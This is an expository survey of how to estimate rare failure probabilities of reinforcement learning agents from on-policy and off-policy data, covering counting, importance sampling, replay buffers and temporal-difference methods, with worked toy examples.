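# Off-policy and on-policy evaluation of rare failures in reinforcement learning

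## Failure probability, on-policy data and off-policy data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. It then receives a reward and a new state. For a simulated car, the state might contain position and speed, and the action might be a turn of the steering wheel. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Policies are usually random, assigning a probability to each possible action. An episode is one run from a starting condition to an end, such as a lap of a track or one attempt by a robot to stay on its feet. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, researchers call the setup a Markov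 decision process.

A well-trained agent may still fail once in a hundred thousand episodes, and anyone who plans to rely on it will want to know that rate beforehand. Evaluators can estimate it using on-policy data, which come from running the agent itself. They can also use off-policy data, which come from a different policy, such as a deliberately reckless one or an older version of the same agent.

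### The failure probability and its error

Someone must first decide what counts as a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, worked with two simulated agents, a car and a humanoid body. The car failed if it hit a wall, the humanoid if its head dropped below a fixed height. They give each episode a failure indicator, a number equal to 1 if the episode contains a failure and 0 if it does not. The indicator depends partly on the starting condition, X, which a tester can choose: the shape of the track, or the humanoid's initial pose. It also depends on Z, which stands for all the remaining chance in the agent and its surroundings, and which the tester can neither set nor observe. The failure probability is then

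p = E[c(X, Z)],

where c is the indicator and E denotes the average over X and Z as they vary in ordinary operation. The policy whose p the tester wants is the target policy. If we credit the agent with a notional reward of 1 for a failure and nothing otherwise, p is simply the expected total reward. Estimating p is therefore a case of policy evaluation, the field's name for working out how much reward a fixed policy will collect.

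In a toy example, an agent passes two gates in every episode. At each gate it takes a risky action with probability 0.01 and a safe one otherwise, independently of its choice at the other gate. The agent fails only if it takes the risky action at both gates, so p = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Relative error, the absolute error divided by the true value, is the useful measure of accuracy for rare failure probabilities, because absolute error is small whenever the estimate and the true value are both close to zero. Suppose an agent's true failure probability is 1 in 10,000 episodes. An estimate of zero has an absolute error of 0.0001 and a relative error of 100%. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 has an absolute error of 0.0009 and a relative error of 900%. Over a million episodes, these estimates correspond to 0 and 1,000 expected failures, while the true expectation is 100.

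Researchers judge estimates of p by their relative error. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, require that the error exceed a chosen fraction of p only with small probability. Uesato and colleagues require the estimate to be within a chosen factor of p with high probability. Their main comparison used a factor of three, so for the two-gate agent any estimate from 1 in 30,000 to 3 in 10,000 would pass. An estimate of zero fails both criteria, however small p is. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, say that methods are usually compared by how much data each needs to reach a given relative error.

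Even very small failure probabilities can matter when a failure is serious enough. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. For that company, a car with a failure probability of one in a billion per mile is worth deploying, but a car with a probability of one in ten million is not, even though the two would look the same on a chart of ordinary performance scores.

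### Learning and evaluation

The terms on-policy and off-policy have two uses that are easy to confuse. One describes how an agent learns. An on-policy learner updates its policy using episodes that the current policy has just produced, then discards them because the update has changed the policy. An off-policy learner keeps old experience and trains on it repeatedly.

In evaluation, "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe how a tester collects data to measure a fixed policy. The tester collects the data by running a policy called the behaviour policy. *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the collection as on-policy if the behaviour policy is the same as the policy under evaluation, and off-policy if it is not.

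How an agent learned does not determine how to evaluate it. Uesato and colleagues trained a humanoid off-policy, with an algorithm called D4PG, but evaluated it on-policy by running the finished agent for 20 million episodes and counting its failures. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Their driving agent learned on-policy, so its learning rule did not need old episodes. The researchers kept records of those episodes anyway and used them for off-policy evaluation, to predict which tracks were likely to cause failures in the final version.

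A tester also cannot take the failure rate from the training log, even for the last stretch of training, when the agent is nearly finished. In *BlinkMimic* (2026), a method for training a simulated humanoid to follow reference motions, the policy that gathers experience in training acts with added noise and under randomised conditions. The deployed policy acts without them, and its parameters are an average over many training updates. The noisy policy fails on some stretches of motion that the deployed policy handles easily, while other failures occur only under deployment conditions and barely show up in the training statistics. Once training is well under way, *BlinkMimic* therefore runs the averaged policy in a second simulator under deployment conditions every 125 iterations and records where the humanoid falls.

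On-policy evaluation also has a weakness, because a finite sample seldom matches the probabilities it was drawn from. Zhong and colleagues call this mismatch sampling error. In their example, a policy chooses action A with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.8. After five visits to the same state, we expect one A and four Bs, but may well see two As and three Bs. They point out that if a tester deliberately steered the choices to one A and four Bs, the data would look more on-policy than the data the policy itself produced. The mismatch soon becomes negligible for common events, but it can determine the whole estimate for rare ones. A tester who runs the two-gate agent for 10,000 episodes has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures and estimating zero, a 37% chance of seeing exactly one and getting the right estimate by luck, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more and estimating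 at least double the true probability.

A perfect score is ambiguous in the same way. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) contrasts 10 safe landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200. Both success rates are 100%, but 200 safe landings justify far more confidence in the controller.

### Three ways in which data can differ from the agent's own operation

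Data can depart from the target agent's ordinary operation in its actions, in its starting conditions or surroundings, or in the version of the agent that produced them. In the two-gate example each departure makes failures more common:

| Source of the episodes | What differs | Expected failures in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself, in ordinary operation | Nothing | 1 |
| A policy that takes the risky action half the time at each gate | Actions | 2,500 |
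| The agent itself, started at the second gate with one risky action already behind it | Starting condition | 100 |
| An older version that takes the risky action with probability 0.05 at each gate | Version of the agent | 25 |

In the textbook case of off-policy data, a different policy chooses the actions in the same world. The tester then corrects for the difference, usually by weighting each episode according to how likely the target policy was to produce it. This works only if the data include the states and actions through which the target policy can fail, a condition called coverage. A behaviour policy that always plays safe at the second gate never produces a failure, so its episodes contain no failures to weight.

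It is often better to vary the agent's surroundings than its actions. Corso, Kim and colleagues note in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) that many policies worth testing are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same state, so all the randomness comes from outside the policy. They cite earlier work on an autonomous car in which the tester's program controlled a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors, and counted a success whenever the car hit the pedestrian. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021), an adversary steers the environment's transitions at each step towards the rare event. The mathematics is the same as when varying the agent's actions, except that the pedestrian's movements replace the actions and a model of how pedestrians normally move replaces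 the target policy.

Data of this kind are still on-policy, because the target policy chose every action, but that doesn't make them representative. A tester who started every episode at the second gate, with the first risk already taken, and simply counted failures would report a rate of 1 in 100, which is a hundred times too high. On-policy data are guaranteed to give a fair count only if the starting conditions and surroundings are also the ordinary ones.

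An older version of the agent differs from the final one in ways that nobody designed. Agents fail often early in training, so the training history already contains many failures, and testers don't need to collect them separately. Uesato and colleagues rely on this history and state their assumption that earlier versions fail in ways related to those of the final one. An old two-gate agent that was reckless at both gates is informative about the new one. If training had removed that recklessness and introduced a new weakness somewhere else, the old record would lead the tester to look in the wrong place.

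### What a replay buffer holds

Most stored experience from older versions of the agent sits in a replay buffer, the memory that supplies an off-policy learner's training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the contents of a standard entry, called a transition: the state, the action, the reward, the next state, and a flag that marks whether the episode ended there. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual buffer as having a fixed size and dropping its oldest transition to make room for each new one. A common size is one million transitions. With the standard setting of one update to the agent for every four steps of experience, the oldest transition in a full buffer is 250,000 updates old.

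This format suits learning better than estimating p. A standard entry does not include the probability with which the old policy chose its action, which a tester needs to reweight the data. Single transitions can also omit what happened earlier in the episode. If the state records only which gate the agent is at, a risky action at the second gate looks the same whether or not the agent also took the risk at the first, even though only one of those episodes is a failure. Some newer buffers avoid both problems. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a buffer for agents based on language models that stores complete episodes, along with the behaviour policy's log-probabilities, the reward and the training step at which the episode took place.

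The age of stored data roughly indicates how far the current policy has drifted from the one that produced them. Fedus and colleagues treat age as a loose proxy and mention an exception, a policy that cycles through a small set of behaviours and so returns to earlier ones. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) provides some evidence that age tracks drift imperfectly. Its filter rejects stored samples when the policy has drifted too far from the one that produced them. Older samples passed less often, but the filter also rejected some of the youngest.

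A buffer is also slow to reflect new failures. In one *BlinkMimic* run, the agent began to fail at a new spot, and the training program responded by starting 18.2% of its practice episodes in the hard stretch. Only 2.5% of the starting points that the learner drew from the buffer came from there, and the share did not recover until the buffer's old data had been replaced, about 400 iterations later. This lag biases risk estimates based on the buffer, because the failures that matter most are those the current agent still has.

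### The dilemma

On-policy data, gathered under ordinary conditions, are representative but contain almost no failures. Uesato and colleagues calculate that a tester would have to run more than 300,000 episodes to have a better than 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall even once, which is more episodes than the agent needed for its entire training. Off-policy data can contain as many failures as the tester wants, but the raw count reflects a different policy from the one being evaluated.

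Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, meet the same difficulty with a language model, for which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. They fine-tuned the model to write programs that always take the same time to compare two secret codes. It fails when it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak the secret. Two thousand runs typically show no failures, so the tester learns only an upper limit on the failure rate and can't tell whether fine-tuning helped. Finding out by counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand runs. When they instead pushed the model's token choices back toward what they were before fine-tuning, 1,024 runs yielded 124 failures. That is enough to work with, but the 12% failure rate is that of the altered model, which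 nobody intends to use.

The accuracy of the estimate then depends on the correction, and a bad correction can be hard to detect. Arief and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two separate failure regions, where the tester samples heavily around one and neglects the other. The estimate is too low, and the spread of the sample, which a tester would normally check, does not reveal the error. A tester who counts failures directly and finds none at least knows how little the test has shown.

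## What theory says about counting and reweighting failures

### Counting failures

A tester who runs the target policy for n episodes and sees K failures can estimate p as K/n, the Monte Carlo estimate. If the episodes are independent and conditions are ordinary, this estimate is right on average and has variance p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p² gives the relative variance:

relative variance = (1 − p)/(np), or about 1/(np) when p is small.

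The typical relative error is one divided by the square root of np, the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires 100 failures, which take about 100/p episodes. For the two-gate agent, whose p is 1 in 10,000, that is a million episodes. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the same calculation for Go2, a four-legged robot whose policy fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. One failure takes roughly 2,800 runs, and 100 failures take 280,000.

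An estimate with a typical error of 10% still has about a one-in-three chance of being off by more than 10%. The two-gate tester needs about 3.8 million episodes to land within 10% of p with 95% confidence. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) derives a more cautious formula from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. That formula gives 20 million episodes for the same target. A 95% chance of landing within the factor of three that Uesato and colleagues used takes only about 50,000 episodes, or five expected failures.

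Often the tester sees no failures. An agent with failure probability p gets through n episodes cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small and falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean episodes, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. For the landing controllers mentioned earlier, 200 safe landings out of 200 give an upper bound of 1.5%. Ten out of ten give an upper bound of 26%, calculated with the exact formula because the approximation is less accurate for small n. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 clean episodes.

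An estimate of zero also distorts comparisons between methods. It has a smaller relative error than an estimate three times too high, even though it is the more dangerous mistake. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead compares methods on a logarithmic scale, where estimates ten times too high and ten times too low have equal error. The paper assigns infinite error to every estimate of zero because badly understating a risk creates false reassurance.

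### Reweighting another policy's failures

Write P(h) for the probability that the target policy produces episode h, B(h) for the probability that the behaviour policy produces it, and c(h) for the failure indicator. Then

p = Σ P(h) c(h) = Σ B(h) × [P(h)/B(h)] × c(h),

where the sums run over all possible episodes. The expression on the right is an average over the behaviour policy's episodes, in which each failure counts for P(h)/B(h) instead of 1. This ratio is the importance weight, w(h). The tester runs the behaviour policy n times, adds up the weights of the failing episodes and divides by n. Statisticians call the method importance sampling.

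P(h) includes the chance of every change in the agent's surroundings, which the tester usually doesn't know. Fortunately both policies act in the same world, so these chances cancel. As Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, write it, the weight is simply a product over the steps of the episode:

w(h) = product of π(action | state) / b(action | state),

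where π is the target policy and b the behaviour policy. The tester only needs the two policies' action probabilities, which is why their absence from a standard replay buffer is such a nuisance.

The derivation relies on coverage. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) state in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that B(h) must be positive for every failing episode that the target policy can produce. The behaviour policy need not produce any successful episodes.

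Coverage makes the estimate right on average, but the variance decides how many episodes it takes. Let F(h) = P(h)c(h)/p, the distribution of the target policy's episodes given that they fail. The estimate divided by p is then the average of F(h)/B(h) over the episodes run, and so

relative variance = χ²(F‖B)/n, where χ²(F‖B) = Σ F(h)²/B(h) − 1.

χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when B rarely produces episodes that are common in F. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 × χ²(F‖B) episodes. Plain counting is the special case B = P, where the divergence is (1 − p)/p and the formula gives the earlier result.

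Work on average reward usually relies on a different divergence, the chi-squared divergence between P and B, which Paczolay and colleagues show equals the variance of the weights over all episodes. This divergence can be misleading for rare failures, because a behaviour policy may differ greatly from the target in its successful episodes and still be excellent for estimating p. Beh and colleagues therefore treat F/B, rather than P/B, as the key ratio.

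The best possible choice is B = F. The behaviour policy then fails in every episode, with the same distribution of failures as the target, and every weight equals p, so a single episode is enough to find p. But *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling from this distribution requires already knowing p. Practical methods therefore look for a proposal distribution close to F. According to Lam and Meesena, a good proposal can make the required number of samples grow only with the logarithm of 1/p, but a badly tuned one can perform very poorly.

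Finding a failure quickly is easier than estimating the failure probability p, and can call for a different proposal. If the behaviour policy fails with probability q, the first failure takes 1/q episodes on average. Among fast proposals, Cohen (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, selects the one that produces the individually most likely failures. Estimation requires sampling the failures that together have the most probability. Suppose an agent has one failing path with probability 3 in a million and a thousand others with probability 1 in 10 million each. A search for the most likely failure would favour the first path, which accounts for only 3% of p.

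### Five ways to measure the two-gate agent

The two-gate agent takes each of its two risks with probability 0.01. If the tester instead runs a behaviour policy that takes each risk with probability 0.5, a quarter of the episodes fail, and each failure has weight (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004. The expected estimate is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, which is the agent's true failure probability. There is only one way to fail, and it occurs with probability 1/4 under the behaviour policy, so the divergence is 4 − 1 = 3 and the tester needs 300 episodes instead of a million.

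Suppose the agent also passes 20 lamp posts in each episode, on the left or right, and that the side doesn't affect failure. The target policy chooses left 99% of the time, while the behaviour policy chooses each side half the time. If the tester includes these choices in the weights, each lamp post multiplies the sum in the divergence by (0.99² + 0.01²)/0.5, or about 1.96. Twenty of them multiply it by about 700,000, and the requirement rises from 300 episodes to about 280 million, which is 280 times as many as counting needs.

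In about 82% of the target policy's failures, the agent passes every post on the left, but the behaviour policy does this in only one episode in a million. A tester who ran 300 episodes would see about 75 failures, almost all with weights near zero, and would usually report a failure probability below 1 in 50 million. The estimated variance would also be tiny, so this small sample would give the tester little warning that the estimate was unreliable.

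Leaving the lamp posts out of the weights solves this problem. Their ratios average 1 and are unrelated to failure, so dropping them doesn't change the expected estimate and brings the number of episodes needed back to 300.

A tester may instead have only the logs of a safer policy, which takes the risk with probability 0.001 at each gate. This policy fails once in a million episodes and each failure has weight 100, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 million episodes. A log of 100,000 episodes contains no failure 90% of the time, and the estimate and its estimated variance are then both zero. If the log does contain one failure, the estimate is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high.

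| Behaviour policy | Its own failure rate | Weight of a typical target failure | Episodes for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target policy itself | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Risk half the time | 1 in 4 | 0.0004 | 300 |
| Risk half the time, 20 lamp posts in the weights | 1 in 4 | 343 | 280 million |
| Risk half the time, lamp posts dropped | 1 in 4 | 0.0004 | 300 |
| Safer policy | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 million |

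Applied to the safer policy's clean log, the 3/n rule gives a ceiling of 3 in 100,000 on that policy's failure probability. The target's true failure probability, p, is more than three times that ceiling, so the ceiling is not valid for the target. Multiplying it by 100, the largest weight a failure can have, gives a valid ceiling for the target of 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times p.

Beh and colleagues prove in general that if the behaviour policy fails far less often than the target, there are sample sizes at which counting works and reweighting does not. Their proof uses n = 1/√(pq), which is 100,000 episodes for the safer policy. We would expect about ten failures in that many episodes of the target policy, but only 0.1 in the log.

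They also give a criterion for when a weighted estimate settles near p as the problem gets harder. The number of episodes must be much larger than w/p, where w is the weight of a typical failure of the target policy. From the table, w/p is 10,000 for counting, 4 for the policy that takes the risk half the time, 1 million for the safer policy and 3.4 million with the lamp posts. So a behaviour policy can fail in a quarter of its episodes and still be useless if its failures are unlike those typical of the target policy.

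This refines a result from Chatterjee and Diaconis's *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), that roughly e^D samples are necessary and sufficient. Here D is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(F/B) over the target's failures. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) argues that this estimate can be far more accurate than one based on the variance, because a few extremely rare, extremely large weights can dominate the variance. For the lamp posts, e^D is about 1.4 million, so 300 episodes are far too few by either estimate.

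### Long episodes and unbounded weights

Real episodes may contain hundreds or thousands of choices, and every one contributes a factor to the weight. Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, bound the variance of the weighted estimate by

(H × r × ρ^H)² / 4n,

where H is the number of steps, r the largest reward per step and ρ the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. This upper bound grows exponentially with H. They cite *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) for a matching kind of lower bound, which shows that under some further assumptions the exponential growth is real. Researchers call it the curse of horizon.

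The variance grows faster when the policies differ more at each step. If the behaviour policy passed the lamp posts on the left 98% of the time instead of 50%, 20 posts would multiply the sum in the divergence by only 1.1, 100 posts by 1.7, and 1,000 posts by about 160. Logs from a slightly older version of an agent may therefore be usable only for short episodes.

With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the variance can be infinite after a single step. In an example from Paczolay and colleagues, two policies draw their actions from normal distributions with the same mean. The weights have infinite variance if the target policy's standard deviation is at least √2 times the behaviour policy's. The behaviour policy then produces extreme actions much less often than the target policy does, so these actions get very large weights when they occur.

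Fitting a proposal to past failures can make the variance of the estimate infinite. Lorek and colleagues show that a Gaussian fitted in the usual way copies the narrow spread of the failures, and may be too narrow to keep the variance finite. They keep it finite by requiring the covariance of each component of the proposal to be more than half that of the original distribution. They also quote the statistician Art Owen, who called importance sampling "the hardest variance reduction method to use well," and warn that even a finite variance can be far too large for the number of samples available.

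A simpler safeguard is defensive sampling, which Paczolay and colleagues use to train policies. The tester runs the target policy itself in a fixed share of episodes and computes all the weights relative to the mixture. If the share is one half, no weight can exceed 2. In the lamp-post example, reaching a 10% error would then take at most about 2 million episodes, even with every irrelevant choice left in the weights. The drawbacks are that half the episodes are ordinary ones, which almost never fail, and that the tester must be able to run the target policy. The Go2 evaluation similarly mixes a small share of other scenarios into its starting conditions, so that every scenario keeps a positive probability.

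### Remedies for extreme weights

We could easily drop the lamp posts because we knew they were irrelevant. Bossens and Thomas try to find irrelevant states from data. One of their tests measures whether the dropped ratios vary with the rest of the estimate. The other builds a model of the environment and drops a state if every action there leads to nearly the same predicted reward. In their four test domains, leaving out the states identified this way consistently reduced variance and improved accuracy.

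For rare failures, "nearly the same" needs a very strict definition, because a tolerance that is harmless for average reward can remove the choice that leads to failure. At the first gate, the risky action raises the two-gate agent's chance of failure from 0 to 0.01. A tester who ignored differences below 0.02 would drop that gate. With data from the policy that takes the risk half the time, the estimate would then be 0.005, which is fifty times too high.

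Per-decision weights avoid this danger. They multiply each reward only by the ratios up to when the reward arrives, since later choices cannot affect it. This removes the lamp posts' ratios without adding bias if the agent passes the lamp posts after the gates, but all 20 ratios stay if it passes them first. A variant called incremental importance sampling keeps only the most recent ratios, so its estimate can be wrong if the decisive mistake happened long before the failure.

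Another approach replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio for each state, which is how often the target policy visits the state divided by how often the behaviour policy does. In the two-gate example, the target policy reaches the second gate having already taken one risk in 1% of episodes, and the behaviour policy, which takes the risk half the time, does so in 50%. The ratio is 0.02 regardless of how many lamp posts came before. Bossens and Thomas explain that the variance of such estimates grows polynomially with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

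The tester must now estimate the visiting frequencies, and rare failures make this difficult. An error of 0.01 in a ratio hardly matters for a common state whose ratio is near 1, but here it would change the estimate by half. The state must also record whether the agent took the first risk. Some versions of the method require a small number of states or a stable long-run pattern of visits.

Doubly robust estimates combine weights with a learned model. The version in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) starts with the model's prediction and adds a weighted correction at each step:

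estimate = V(s₀) + Σ ρₜ × [rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

For failure probabilities, V is the predicted chance of failure from a state, Q is the same prediction after a particular action, r is 1 at the failure and 0 otherwise, and ρₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t. If the model is good, the terms in brackets are small, so large weights add little error. The corrections keep the estimate right on average even with a poor model, as long as the behaviour probabilities are known. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) proves a related property for records that leave out some of what influenced the actions: the bias is a product of two estimation errors, so it is small if either error is small.

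These corrections come only from episodes that reach a point where the model is wrong. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that two risky actions cause a failure half the time, so its estimate of p is half the true value. If the safer policy's log has no episode with two risky actions, it contains nothing to correct that estimate. A model fitted to data without failures may predict zero everywhere. The formula then reduces to per-decision weighting, and the estimate is also zero.

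Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This limits the influence of a few huge weights and keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. It also introduces some bias in small samples, and Bossens and Thomas note that the variance is still exponential in episode length.

Self-normalising can also make estimates of rare failures worse, because it makes them depend on successful episodes. With the policy that takes the risk half the time, it raises the number of episodes needed from 300 to almost 800. With the ideal policy, which always takes both risks, every episode fails with the same weight, so self-normalising wrongly gives a failure rate of 100%. Ordinary weighting would give exactly 1 in 10,000.

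The usual warning sign for bad weights is a low effective sample size, the number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative as the weighted ones. It is usually computed as (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly n divided by 1 + χ²(P‖B). Because this formula uses all episodes, it is a poor guide to rare failures. In the two-gate example, 300 episodes of the policy that takes the risk half the time have an effective size of only 78, yet they give as accurate an estimate of p as a million episodes of the target policy. The safer policy's 100,000 episodes have an effective size of about 86,000 but most likely contain no failure.

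The same formula works better when applied only to the failing episodes. It gives about 75 for the 300 good episodes, and zero for the safer policy's log if that log contains no failures. When the lamp posts are left in the weights, it usually falls to between one and three, which shows the problem that the estimated variance did not. It still cannot detect a type of failure that is missing from the data, as in the two-region example of Arief and colleagues.

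For average reward, Bossens and Thomas cite a Cramér–Rao bound, which is a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. It implies a mean squared error of at least the order of H²/n, and one of the visitation-based methods comes close to this in small environments. But the bound is on absolute error, and an absolute error of 0.001 would be excellent for most average rewards and ten times too large for the two-gate agent. Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, prove that learning a policy within ε of the best takes at least the order of 1/ε² episodes. Their bound applies to learning a good policy, so it doesn't set a minimum number of episodes for evaluating a fixed one.

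### Sampling off-policy on purpose

The two-gate example shows that on-policy data are not always best for evaluating a policy. A tester who can choose the behaviour policy can benefit from that choice in two distinct ways.

Zhong and colleagues' robust on-policy sampling keeps the data representative of the target policy while reducing random variation in how often each action appears. Before each action, the program checks which actions appear in the data more often than the target policy would choose them, and makes those actions less likely. The tester then takes an unweighted average. As the number of visits m to a state grows, the relative entropy between the action frequencies in the data and the target policy's probabilities shrinks like 1/m² instead of 1/m.

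The method's estimates of average reward had lower error than those from ordinary on-policy sampling on all four test problems: a simple choice between several options, a grid world and two versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole. It also made good use of 100 old episodes from a slightly different policy by steering new episodes towards whatever the old ones lacked. Its advantage shrank as more of the randomness came from the environment, which the tester doesn't control.

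None of these tests involved rare failures, but the two-gate example suggests what would happen. If the program always takes the most under-represented action, as the theory assumes, and the state records the first risk, it would typically produce its first failure after about 100 episodes. A tester who stopped at 1,000 episodes would estimate a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. The estimate would be within about 10% by 100,000 episodes, whereas ordinary counting would need a million. That is a useful reduction, but the number of episodes needed still grows in proportion to 1/p.

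The other way is to make failures more common and correct with weights. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Behaviour Policy Optimization*, build on a formula that sets the behaviour policy step by step:

b(action | state) ∝ π(action | state) × √(expected squared future reward after that action).

If the only reward is 1 for a failure, the expected squared reward is the chance of failing after that action. For example, the target might choose a common action 99% of the time, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure afterwards, and a rare action 1% of the time, with a 1-in-100 chance. Under the formula, the tester would choose the two actions about equally often. In the original two-gate example, the formula gives the ideal policy, which is to choose the risky action every time.

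Goodall and colleagues prove that such a policy never gives a higher variance than on-policy sampling, and gives a lower one unless all the actions in a state have the same expected squared reward. The proof assumes that those expected values are known exactly and that the weights are not capped. In their experiments, they estimated the values with a neural network and capped the weights. They used the method to train simulated robots and compared it with PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the average reward after training was 1,106 with PPO and as much as 1,690 with their method. The data therefore helped the robots learn, but the experiments didn't measure the accuracy of any failure probability. The paper's only rare event is a toy example, a draw above 4 from a standard normal distribution, which has a probability of about 1 in 32,000.

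The formula also requires the chance of failure after each action, which the tester doesn't know. If the tester has seen no failures, the estimate may be zero after every action, and the formula can't be used to choose a behaviour policy. If the estimate is wrongly zero after only some actions, the behaviour policy never takes them and coverage is lost. Lorek and colleagues call the lack of early failures a "cold start" and deal with it by aiming first at milder events and raising the threshold in stages. Their tests cover events with probabilities from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the events are defined on bell-curve distributions, not on the behaviour of a trained agent.

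A behaviour policy tuned in a simulator can also work less well in the real world. In *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) let an adversary alter the environment to make each method's estimates as variable as possible. This raised the variance of robust on-policy sampling and of an earlier variance-minimising method more than that of plain on-policy counting. Their own method, which trains the behaviour policy against such an adversary, had the smallest increase. It also had a lower variance than on-policy sampling when all the methods faced the same altered environment. The tests used randomly generated decision problems and a stock-ordering task, and again measured average reward.

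Recent results show that deliberate off-policy sampling can estimate average reward better than on-policy sampling, but the case for using it on rare failures in trained agents rests on theory and toy examples. All methods that weight whole episodes share a limit. Beh and colleagues show that the estimate converges only if the expected number of failures in the data, nq, grows without bound, because otherwise there is always some chance that the estimate is zero. Temporal-difference learning, which estimates a state's value from the estimated values of the states that follow it, can sometimes get around this limit by joining parts of different episodes.

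## What theory says about learning failure probabilities from short stretches of experience

Temporal-difference learning can combine parts of different episodes, so no single episode has to run from an ordinary start to a failure. It can use some stretches of experience to estimate how often the agent reaches a dangerous state, and stretches from other runs to estimate how often that state leads to failure.

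### Failure probability as a value function

Let u(s) be the probability that the target policy, starting from state s, fails before the episode ends safely. At a failure u is 1, and at a safe end it is 0. In every other state,

u(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × u(s′),

where P(s′ | s) is the probability that the target policy's next state is s′. In words, the risk now equals the average risk one step later. This is the Bellman equation for failure, and the overall failure probability p is the average of u over ordinary starting states.

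In reinforcement learning terms, u is a value function, the expected future reward from each state, with a reward of 1 at failure and 0 elsewhere. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the usual equation for such functions. It includes a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that shrinks later rewards. For failure probabilities, γ has to be 1. With γ = 0.99, a failure 500 steps into an episode would count for 0.0066 instead of 1, and u would no longer be a probability.

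Chemists call the same function the committor, the probability that a molecule reaches one shape before another. Much of the theory on rare events comes from chemistry.

### Estimating risk from fragments

Cheng and Weare analyse a method called least-squares temporal-difference estimation, or LSTD, in its simplest form, a table with one entry per state. For a failure probability it works as follows:

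1. Run the target policy from many starting states for a fixed number of steps, the lag time. Stop early if the agent fails or finishes safely.
2. For each state i, calculate what share of the fragments that began there finished in each state j.
3. Write down the Bellman equation for every state, using these shares in place of the true probabilities.
4. Solve all the equations together.

A fragment that never comes near a failure still helps, because it shows how often one state leads to another. Some fragments must end in failure, or the estimate is zero everywhere, but these can start one step away from it. The starting states don't have to be sampled in their ordinary proportions. If the lag time is longer than every episode, the method becomes plain Monte Carlo.

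Suppose a car crashes only if it drifts to the edge of its lane, then onto the shoulder, then into the barrier. At each stage, the car drifts further with probability 0.01, and otherwise it recovers and the episode ends safely. The failure probability is 0.01³, or one in a million.

A tester with a simulator starts 10,000 one-step fragments at each stage. About 100 of each 10,000 go on to the next stage, and LSTD multiplies the three observed shares. For small errors, the relative variances add up:

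relative variance = 3 × 0.99/(10,000 × 0.01) = 0.0297.

The typical relative error with 30,000 transitions is the square root of this, about 17%. Matching that accuracy by counting crashes in complete episodes would take about 34 million episodes, nearly all of which would end at the first stage.

Now suppose the 30,000 transitions come from ordinary episodes. About 29,700 of them start at the first stage, 297 at the second and only 3 at the third. There is a 97% chance that none ends in a crash, in which case LSTD estimates zero. Multiplying the observed shares just gives the number of crashes divided by the number of episodes, because the numbers of cars that reached the second and third stages cancel.

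The same cancellation happens for any agent if the table has a separate entry for each relevant state and the data are complete episodes from ordinary starts. Every arrival in a state then has a matching departure, and one-step LSTD gives exactly the Monte Carlo estimate of p. The saving in the car example came from combining temporal-difference learning with good coverage of the later stages.

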